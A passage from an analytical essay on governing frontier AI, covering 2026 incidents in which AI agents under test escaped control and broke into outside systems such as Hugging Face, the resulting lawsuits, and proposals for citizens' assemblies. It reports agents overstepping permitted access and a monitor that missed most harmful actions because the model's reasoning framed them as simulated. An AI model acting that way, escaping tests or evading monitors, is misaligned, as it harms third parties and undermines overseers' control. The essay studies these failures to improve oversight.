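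If a customer had run the test, Anthropic could have blamed the customer's set-up and the customer could have blamed the model. Anthropic was both developer and operator, so it could make neither argument. But when one company fills both roles, nobody outside it has a contractual reason to ask for its logs. A retailer that notices something odd can question the hiring vendor, but the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked didn't know there was anyone to question. Nobody learned of the January case for about seven months, although it was easy to decide who should answer for it.

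The roles were different in a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions. Because the institute, as the operator, chose to provide that access, it should carry more of the responsibility for an accident than Irregular does. Anthropic would still have to answer for how the model behaved.

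### Prosecutors turn to general laws

State attorneys general reacted faster than any specialised AI regulator. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand from 15 states. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026), the states wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were under control. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August under laws against deceiving consumers. California issued its own subpoena on 30 September.

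California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

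OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models also harmed outsiders and went unnoticed for longer. But OpenAI's staff had seen warnings, hundreds of its agents attacked, and the company is accused of withholding information from investigators. These are good reasons to start with OpenAI, but not to ignore other developers. The US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly looking at several developers in the autumn (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

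Little law is written for unreleased AI models, as California's legal grounds show. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, where much of the argument is about whether OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. But Hugging Face's complaint would be that somebody broke into its systems, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers. The other ground, public nuisance, fits better because it concerns dangers to the community.

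Each violation of the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. It might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The court orders California wants are likely to matter more than the penalties, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Neither the penalties nor the orders would clearly pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" (quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

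### Could a check of the finished model have helped?

Apollo Research, which now has evaluators at OpenAI, argued in September that checks of a finished model could not have caught events like these. It is clearly right about timing. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and the model that did most of it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an auditor who waited for a finished product would have had nothing to examine.

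A check of the product might even have been reassuring, because OpenAI found after the attack that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic's pre-release audits didn't reveal misalignment this severe either.

Apollo's argument is weaker if it means that tests of a finished model can't reveal the tendency at all. Anthropic later built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and reports that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The exact rates mean little, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but Mythos 5 stood out enough that a similar test before release, which nobody had thought to run, would have raised the alarm.

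The test records already contained the evidence of the break-ins, which supports Apollo's case for letting outsiders into the company. Those outsiders would need to read the records themselves instead of relying on an AI monitor. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

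Access would not have been enough at OpenAI, though. The employees on call on 27 June had found the right test and let it continue. An embedded evaluator could have disagreed but could not have stopped the run. OpenAI needed someone outside the testing team with the authority to halt the tests, and to keep them halted after 5 July until the company understood what its agents had been doing.

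## Where in the chain could a citizens' assembly act?

Engineers, evaluators, executives and prosecutors all dealt with the break-ins of 2026, but nobody asked the public how much danger to outsiders is acceptable in a hacking test. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials settle such questions in private. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But a regulator can't learn from that poll what the standards should contain. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only a broad indication of how people might judge different proposals. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to know what people would choose after hearing the evidence and debating it.

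### From lottery to report

Organisers usually begin by inviting several thousand people at random. Most ignore the invitation, and those who accept tend to be better educated than average, so the organisers hold a second lottery among the volunteers, with quotas for such things as age, sex, region and education. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places, and 600 of them have degrees, although only 35% of the population does. The organisers draw 35 of the 600 graduates and 65 of the 400 non-graduates. A graduate then has about a 6% chance of a place, and a non-graduate about 16%.

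The quotas correct only for what the organisers ask about. If people who fear AI are keener to volunteer, the assembly will contain too many of them unless the organisers also ask about attitudes to AI.

The members then hear evidence. The standards in Involve's *7. Generative learning* include balanced information, witnesses with a range of views, and enough time for members to ask their own questions. Members should also choose at least some of the witnesses. Somebody still has to draw up the initial list, and *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) found little guidance on how to do it. The choice is especially delicate for AI, because many people who know how a frontier model works have worked for a company that makes one.

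Trained facilitators run the discussions, usually in small groups so that confident speakers don't dominate. Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describes an online version with 44 groups of ten. An AI system showed transcripts, reminded quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could live with it. This rule kept out the most drastic ideas, but it could also let one stubborn member block a warning.

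Finally, the members agree on recommendations and send a report to whoever convened them. Members can't stand for re-election, so they have no campaign donors to please, as Claudia Chwalisz of DemNext told the Denizen podcast. They also have less to lose by being critical than an evaluator who hopes the developer will invite them back.

One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with the authority to set binding goals. Most designs for AI assemblies would give them less power, and the designs differ a lot in what the assemblies would do.

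| Job | Who convenes it? | What may members see? | Whom does the result bind? | Who must reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness to a slowdown | A global body, probably through the UN | Evaluators' findings | Nobody directly | Nobody |
| Setter of values, later judge of conduct | Ideally a legislature | Evidence on risks and benefits; later, records of what happened | Whoever the legislature says | The company and its regulator, if the law requires it |
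| Author of rules | The US government | Candidate rules and tests of models trained on them | Companies that want federal contracts | Nobody; a company complies or gives up the contracts |
| Standing channel to the UN | Local organisers with a shared secretariat | Briefings and local experience | Nobody | Nobody so far |

### A witness to the race

Eleven days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a way to sustain a slowdown. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) describes two connected races. Each company fears that if it slowed down, its rivals would not, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

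Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Each hunter would rather share the stag, so he goes after the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Whether a company slows down can depend heavily on how much it trusts its rivals to do the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth 0. With one rival, the company should slow down if it is more than 60% sure that the rival will too. With five rivals, all five must slow down for the company to get the 10. If it is 85% sure of each, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five slow down is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so the company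 races. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance is about 77%, so it slows down.

To create that trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators can do some of the verification. But the developer engages them and sets the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports can do little to reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The witness would be a global assembly independent of companies and governments.

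They are right about the evaluators, but an assembly would fix only part of the problem. Its members can't inspect a training run themselves, and if a developer hides a model from the evaluators, the assembly won't know about it either. But an assembly could help choose the evaluators and their thresholds, and a rival would care about both.

It's also doubtful that the race is a stag hunt. Suppose racing alone, while everyone else slows down, is worth 12, because the winner takes most of the market. Then even a company certain that its rivals will hold back does better by racing, so reassuring it makes no difference. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but that possibility deters the leader only if the leader believes in it. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who seems to prefer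 racing to holding back, saying of superintelligence, "We need to win this SI race absolutely."

Tang (2026) had made a rather different argument the week before in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, warning that under voluntary pledges, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang wanted shared rules like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. That treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so it didn't rely on trust alone.

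A witness with no power to punish could still help if cheating came to light quickly. Suppose evaluators expose a cheat within weeks and its rivals start racing again. The cheat's head start is then brief and worth perhaps 7 instead of 12, so a shared slowdown, worth 10, is the better choice again. The rivals punish the cheat, much as parliament may act on an audit office's report. But an assembly that meets over several weekends is too slow to report the breach in time, so evaluators would have to publish it themselves, using thresholds the assembly had approved beforehand.

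The September pledges came from American companies, so the scheme would also need evaluators in China. A 100-member assembly drawn in proportion to world population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. The US government might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Secret ballots would help, though they wouldn't protect a member who asked an awkward question in public.

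The UN is the obvious candidate to convene the assembly, but a separate body should choose the witnesses and run the meetings, because the UN's members are governments, including the two in the race.

Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They have modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator of American securities brokers. But FINRA works under the US securities regulator, and there is no equivalent regulator above the new body. A citizens' assembly could question the authority in public, but it couldn't replace a regulator that can overrule and fine it.

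### Values first, judgment afterwards

An assembly could do a more modest job without monitoring the race. Overseeing AI involves deciding which risks are worth taking, diagnosing technical failures, responding to emergencies, and judging afterwards whether the people in charge behaved properly. People chosen by lot are well suited to weighing risks and judging conduct, but badly suited to diagnosing failures and handling emergencies.

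In OpenAI's July incident, specialists had to work out within hours how AI agents had taken over an internal service, and the details would have been useful to an attacker. An assembly takes weeks to gather, and each additional person who sees such details could leak them. But members don't need to understand the code to decide whether a company may keep running hacking tests after losing control of an agent, because that decision is about who should bear a risk and for what benefit.

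An assembly could have answered this question months earlier with a rule, for example that tests stop once an agent reaches the internet without permission and restart only when somebody outside the testing team agrees. Staff could still have acted at once in an emergency, and they would have known what they weren't allowed to do. By OpenAI's own account, the rule would already have applied in late May.

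A second assembly could later judge whether the company had followed the rule. New members would be better than the original ones, who might want to defend their own work. The assembly would need the timeline, the staff's decisions and the evaluators' findings, with dangerous technical details removed. Investigators would first need to establish the facts, since METR and Redwood didn't examine the quality of OpenAI's response.

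A legislature would be the best body to convene the assembly, because it can require companies to produce records and can give the company and the regulator a deadline, say three months, to answer each criticism in public. The assembly's verdict shouldn't decide anyone's legal liability, because a court has to hear the defendant's evidence under stricter rules.

The line between values and technical analysis isn't always clear. Choosing which groups to compare in a bias test, for instance, involves both. Assembly members may also judge some kinds of evidence too harshly. Rountree (2021) analysed two Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which panels of citizens examine a ballot measure for other voters, and argues that the members came to judge claims by how verifiable they seemed. That habit is good for judging past conduct, where logs and emails exist, but it could mislead people setting limits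 for the future, because nobody can verify a warning about a model that doesn't exist yet. Organisers could ask members what limit they would want under each of several forecasts, instead of which forecast is right.

### A council to choose constitutions

Some developers write a "constitution" of values and instructions to use in training their models. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore complains that a small team at Anthropic wrote the January 2026 version of its constitution with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the model's tens of millions of users.

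In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council that would give the public a choice of constitutions. Its 100 members, a representative group of Americans chosen at random, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions from those that developers, research organisations and the public submit. A public submission would need at least 100,000 signatures.

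The federal government would then buy only models that followed one of the three constitutions. A developer could refuse and give up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so, and he thinks many private customers would prefer models that met the same standard. The constitutions would last two years, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, could reconvene the Council sooner if new capabilities made one inadequate.

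Choosing a constitution is quicker than drafting one, and less likely to produce a muddle than having 100 people write the text together. But it gives a lot of power to those who supply the texts. Developers could submit several constitutions each, while an ordinary citizen would need 100,000 supporters to submit one. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and CAISI would vet it and analyse the submissions. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The Council would be more independent if its members could call their own witnesses and ask for changes before choosing.

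Another problem with allowing three constitutions is that, on any single issue, the standard is only as strict as the most lenient of them. Suppose two require a model to stop whenever it may be attacking a real company, and the third lets the customer decide. A developer that finds caution inconvenient will pick the third.

Someone also has to check that a model behaves as its constitution requires. Frazier would have CAISI evaluate the models trained under each constitution. This is essential, because a company could otherwise adopt an admirable constitution and win the contract without changing its product much. Even with these evaluations, a company could sell a compliant version to the government and a different one to everyone else.

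### A constitution for the whole world

Landemore's plan would go further and produce a global constitution for AI. It begins with the AI companies, because nobody else can question so many people so fast. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. The companies would ask their users what AI should do and never do, and use their models to turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. If there was time, countries would hold their own assemblies and referendums, and the UN would convene a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text.

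Landemore concedes that the companies' models aren't neutral editors. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, and then letting people correct it.

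That would make the drafting easier to check, but a few companies would still control all the models. They should also publish a large anonymised sample of the answers, so that outsiders could try to reproduce the draft. The sample of people is also a problem, because even a billion users are only about an eighth of humanity and exclude everyone without internet access. A carefully balanced draw of a few thousand people might give a fairer picture.

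No court could enforce the finished constitution but, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, governments and campaigners could invoke it against those who broke it. Landemore expects that anyone who refused to take part would lose access to joint research, supplies of computer chips and diplomatic credibility. That threat might work on a country that has to import its chips, but it would work much less well on the United States, whose companies design the most advanced chips and whose government controls their export.

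### From local meetings to the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its interim secretariat is the British organisation Connected by Data, and the campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups in India, Uganda and Latin America. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and then recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum on the subject. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

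The executive summary of the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a link between local deliberation and global forums. A village whose clinic uses diagnostic software and a city whose employers use hiring tools could each discuss what they had seen, and the secretariat could pass common concerns to the UN. This would cost much less than flying members to a world assembly and would reach people who don't use chatbots but are affected by AI.

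Local meetings differ in their questions, their briefings and how they choose people, so their results are hard to combine. If 40 of 50 meetings ask for a right to human review, most people may want it, or the toolkit may have suggested it. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) would partly address this by having all the local partners follow a common framework. Another would fund an expert group to put AI questions to existing assemblies, such as asking a standing climate assembly about the environmental effects of AI.

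The larger weakness is that no government or company has to answer an assembly's recommendations. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning, drawn from studies of online participation in the United States and Singapore, that large numbers of people can take part without gaining real influence if no institution commits to them. The UN dialogue could start by publishing a written answer to each recommendation before its next meeting. It couldn't make a company obey, but people would learn which of their proposals had failed and why.

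António Guterres is stepping down as UN secretary-general after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), so supporters of the Track will have to win over his successor.

### The hiring tool and a frontier release

Suppose a city council wants to use the hiring tool for its own recruitment and convenes 50 residents before signing the contract. The residents need to know that, with a cut-off of 50, only a fifth of carers pass, compared with half of equally qualified candidates who aren't carers. They don't need to see the source code. They might decide that a missing year shouldn't count at all, or that the pass rates may differ by no more than five percentage points.

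New York City's law leaves that choice open because it requires employers to publish a ratio but sets no minimum. The residents' limit would also reveal a fault that the auditor's standard for the model missed, because the limit applies to who gets through, not to the model's raw scores. The council could write the limit into its contract with the vendor and publish its reasons if it rejected any of the residents' advice. The residents couldn't permit illegal discrimination.

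A year later, a new group could look at the overall results and how the council had handled complaints. It shouldn't read applicants' CVs or decide individual cases, so a rejected carer would still need a court or a data protection authority. If a private retailer used the tool, a legislature would have to convene the assembly and turn its advice into law, because the retailer has little reason to convene one itself. The Constitution Council would hardly help the carer, because a general instruction to treat people fairly doesn't stop a vendor from doubling the weight of a rating or a retailer from setting a harsh cut-off.

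A decision about releasing a frontier model has to be made much faster. Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which would help both defenders and attackers, and wants to release it in 30 days. Nobody could recruit and brief an assembly by then. But an earlier assembly could have recommended that makers of widely used software get any such model 60 days before the public, and a legislature could have adopted the rule. Evaluators would test the model, a regulator would decide whether the rule applied, and a later assembly would review how they had all behaved. Its members would see the test results but not the software flaws the model had found.

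The Constitution Council would already be in office and could meet within days, but it chooses constitutions and has no say over release dates. Landemore and Tang's witness might be more useful, because if evaluators could assure rivals that the developer was keeping to the 60 days, the rivals would have less reason to rush out their own models. A rule about release would still not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. To cover such attacks, the assembly's rules would have to apply from the time a developer starts training and testing a model.

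## Would a citizens' assembly be competent, heeded and accountable?

Rules about testing and releasing AI models are technical, and people may doubt that a group chosen by lot could write good ones. A government or company could also ignore the group's advice. If it followed the advice, the rest of the public could ask why they should accept the judgment of people they never chose. There is evidence on all three concerns, but most of it comes from assemblies with easier jobs than overseeing a frontier developer.

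### What people learn in a weekend

The best measurements come from deliberative polls. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing materials, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate such a poll about its own products. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the forum about how chatbots should behave that Stanford University ran for Meta in October 2023. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Another 1,108 answered both surveys without briefing or discussion.

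Participants learned something, but not a lot, even though the briefing materials contained all the answers. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, rose from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 40% to 60% in Germany. But only 24% of the Americans could say afterwards what kind of data language models learn from, up from 20%. Brazilians got slightly worse at describing how chatbots work. Chang and colleagues report these scores only for participants, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice.

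These scores would be alarming if the participants had to find out why an AI agent had escaped from a test. They matter less for deciding whether a chatbot may use past conversations without telling the user, which was one of the questions Meta asked.

Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' opinions with those of a comparison group on 36 proposals in four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. In 30 of them the difference was statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. The largest shift was in Brazil, against using past conversations without telling the user. In the United States, only four of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference. People may hear the other side and still think they were right, so an unchanged opinion isn't a failure. But the comparison is imperfect. Only 39% of those invited to the forum turned up, while 74% of the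 comparison group completed their surveys, so the participants may have been keener than the people they were compared with.

Views also changed in the comparison group. Between the two surveys, Germans who had not deliberated became noticeably more hostile to people secretly using chatbots in their relationships. Without the comparison group, a change like that would look like an effect of deliberation.

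In early 2024, 60 people chosen by lot met for three weekends to discuss AI during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024) reports that their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Their agreement that AI threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is odd, because the members warned in their own text of rising unemployment and less money for social security. Nobody tested what the members had learned, and the organisers deliberately did not cover how AI works.

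More trust doesn't mean more competence, and the choice of speakers may have contributed to the trust. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) reports that the organisers worried about how critical the members were early on, and changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. More than 40 experts took part, but critical voices from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. Petit and Oleart attended every session but could follow only the French-speaking working groups. They call their method interpretive, though the change of speakers is a fact that depends little on interpretation. Press Club Brussels Europe notes that the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment went further than EU policy, so they weren't simply repeating the official position.

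A Swiss assembly in November 2025 had a similar result, again with no comparison group. Its 40 members spent four days on AI, agreed on 20 proposals and became more favourable to the technology. The recruitment figures in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) are more informative. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered but only 7% of the volunteers. The final draw raised their share to 8% of the members and reduced the share of graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the members. But nine out of ten people never answered the letter, and the organisers suspect many of them felt they knew too little about AI.

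### Public input into a model

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Landemore points out that in some areas this model was less biased than the one trained on the company's own principles. This is evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but it is weak evidence about deliberation, because the participants voted on short statements online and didn't meet to argue about them.

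*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that the principles affected only part of the model's training and left every other decision with the company. It also finds some of the statements too vague to guide a design, such as "AI should be more convenient". Both criticisms are fair. An engineer couldn't act on a principle like that, and a facilitator meeting the participants in person could at least have asked what it meant.

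More recent exercises vary a lot in who takes part. The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange brought together 99 people for a day in spring 2026. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, they came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public. This was an assembly of stakeholders rather than people drawn by lot, so it can't show whether randomly chosen people would be competent. The Exchange recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and, sensibly, called for clearer legal responsibility when AI contributes to a harmful clinical decision.

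The exercise closest to the hiring tool case was a deliberation on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about topics including the legal responsibilities of the software's developers and deployers. The comparison groups had 273 and 67 people respectively. An assembly on hiring software should use the same design and also test the knowledge of both the participants and the comparison group.

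### Why some assemblies change the law

Supporters of assemblies nearly always mention Ireland. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites its assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to successful referendums in 2015 and 2018. It also notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has documented close to 600 deliberations based on random selection in 20 years. Two famous successes out of 600 don't show how a typical assembly fares, so it helps to look at what happened after several assemblies.

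| Body | Who chose the subject? | What was supposed to follow? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assemblies, 2012–2018 | Government and parliament | A response from government or parliament, and a referendum on any constitutional change | Voters approved same-sex marriage and ended the constitutional ban on abortion |
| French climate convention, 2019–2020 | The government | The president had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" | A climate law that weakened many of them |
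| East Belgium, since 2019 | A permanent council of citizens | Parliament debates the recommendations and explains any rejection | A regular channel into a small regional parliament |
| Paris, since 2021 | The members | The city council considers bills drafted with the assembly | A bill on homelessness, adopted in 2024 |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | The government | The foreign ministry passes the report to politicians | Nine broad messages |
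| Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | A university's AI centre | No duty on anyone to reply | Twenty proposals |

In Ireland, only a referendum can change the constitution. Once the government had agreed to hold one, it couldn't quietly drop the proposal. Politicians made up a third of the convention that recommended same-sex marriage, and they could defend the result in parliament. Even so, many of the convention's other recommendations led to no change, and in 2015 voters heavily rejected its proposal to lower the minimum age for the presidency.

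The French convention had 150 members and produced 149 proposals. President Macron immediately rejected three and promised to take the others forward. The government counted most of the proposals as wholly or partly adopted, while the environmental news site Reporterre found in 2021 that only about 10% had come through intact. Both counts can be right, because a proposal that was weakened can still be counted as partly adopted. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

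A president's personal promise was weaker than it sounded, because parliament hadn't made it and no vote was due. There were also so many proposals that it was easy to keep only the least demanding ones. In Ireland there was a single question, and voters could see immediately whether politicians had put it to them.

The permanent bodies can also return to a subject that politicians would rather forget, which a one-off panel can't do once its members have gone home. The Belgian AI panel asked explicitly for a follow-up but had no way to insist on one. In East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, a permanent council of 24 citizens picks the subjects and follows up on the recommendations. In Paris's permanent body, citizens and legislators draft measures together, which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy credits with producing more durable policy.

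It also matters who chooses the question. The Belgian government asked its panel how AI should develop in Europe, which assumes that it should. A standing council could have asked whether some uses should be allowed at all.

Judging by these cases, linking an assembly's recommendations to a vote seems to have the most effect, and a duty to reply is the easiest condition to add. There are too few cases to be sure, and a government that accepts strong conditions may have been willing to act anyway. It also helps if the body that asks for advice can carry it out. Snohomish County in Washington State invited 40 randomly selected residents to consider how the county itself should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county can adopt these without a treaty or any company's consent, so it should be easy to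 see in a year or two how many it has adopted.

### When a company asks the questions

Companies can also act on advice directly, and several have sought it from the public. In 2022, Meta consulted nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, then ran forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025 it joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit groups vetted the briefing materials. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step.

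This is a sensible finding, and the forums seem to have been competently run. Broxmeyer says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) doesn't commit the company to changing anything. If a company never says which decision a forum is meant to inform, it can act on the answers it likes and nobody can show that it ignored the others.

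The other developers' records aren't encouraging. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Anthropic experimented with public input, but later wrote its 2026 constitution largely in-house.

Companies also choose questions about how a product should behave. None of these forums asked whether a developer should run hacking tests with the safeguards off, or who should pay when an agent breaks into someone else's systems. A company could make its next forum much more credible by announcing beforehand which decision depends on it and answering each recommendation afterwards. Some people still won't be persuaded. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology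 companies.

### Lafont and Landemore

Suppose a law made an assembly's decisions binding, and 100 members decided that a developer must stop its hacking tests after any escape. Millions of people who disagree would have to live with the decision, although they never heard the witnesses and can't vote the members out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont calls this blind deference in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Voters also defer to parliament, but they can replace its members at an election.

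Lafont argues that an assembly's members are like everyone else only when they arrive. Deliberation is supposed to change their minds, and the more it does, the less they resemble the public outside. If it changes nothing, an ordinary poll would have given the same result for less money. Petit and Oleart quote her conclusion: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Lafont would keep assemblies, but she wants them to inform and provoke public debate instead of replacing it.

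Landemore gives assemblies a much larger role. In *Open Democracy*, also from 2020, she argues that a lottery is democratic in a way elections aren't, because it gives everyone the same chance of a seat, including people who could never win a campaign. Voters could approve the whole arrangement, seats would rotate, and assemblies would stay open to outside proposals and to challenge by referendum. Members would publish their reasons for others to examine. On this view the deference isn't blind, and it may be no greater than what voters owe a parliament whose bills they never read.

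Landemore is right that elected legislatures get more credit for accountability than they deserve. Her reply works best where a public vote follows the assembly. In Ireland, neither the government nor voters deferred blindly to an assembly on gender equality. The government changed the assembly's wording, and in March 2024 voters rejected the two resulting constitutional amendments. But publishing reasons doesn't help someone who finds them bad and has no way to act on that judgment.

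Chance is another reason not to let a single assembly decide. Suppose the whole public would split exactly evenly after hearing the evidence. A random group of 100 would produce a majority of at least 55 to 45 about 37% of the time, and a second assembly might decide the opposite. Organisers could run two assemblies in parallel on the same question, or require a two-thirds majority.

Most of Lafont's objection no longer applies if the assembly advises and a legislature decides. Legislators then answer to voters for accepting or rejecting the advice, which also provides the accountability, in Bovens's sense, that a dissolved assembly lacks. The remaining worry is that assemblies draw attention away from parties, unions and campaign groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to such lasting publics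 and less to random selection. These groups will outlast the assembly, so they should at least be able to give evidence and respond to the report.

### Capture, secrecy and speed

Whoever runs an assembly can influence it without meaning to. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the AI centre that organised and co-funded it gave the introductory talk on AI. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named the centre's university, EPFL, among the examples. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that anyone steered them. Still, an assembly run by a trade union might have made different proposals.

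Professional organisers who hope for the next contract also have a reason to avoid embarrassing their client, much as the auditors in Gujarat did. According to Petit and Oleart, the consultancy Missions Publiques helped run the Belgian panel and had a leading role in the European Commission's panels. Landemore, Sorota and Tang suggested that the UN should commission a global assembly and leave its design to separate groups, including former assembly members and leaders in AI. Including former members is a good idea, but leaders in AI shouldn't design a body that may have to judge them. It would be better to let the developer and its critics each name some of the witnesses, and to publish the list before the first meeting.

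Secrecy is a harder problem because assemblies have little experience with it. The Belgian, Swiss and Meta exercises dealt with general questions that could be answered without a developer's confidential records. An assembly reviewing a break-in would need some of those records. Jurors sometimes hear confidential evidence and can be punished for disclosing it, so secrecy doesn't rule out ordinary people. For the most dangerous details, evaluators could write a summary, and a second team with the same access could confirm that it leaves out nothing important. The members would still have to trust experts, as they do when they hear expert witnesses.

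Even a quick exercise is slow by the standards of AI. Meta's forum took one weekend in October 2023, and the results came out the following April. The Swiss report appeared three months after the last meeting. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in one week in 2025, but those users never heard one another's arguments. A permanent body whose members are already in place can avoid months of recruitment. Brussels has a recurring climate assembly whose fourth edition, with about 65 residents, took up digital technology this autumn (Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). A body like that could revise a rule fairly quickly.

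### Which jobs does the evidence support?

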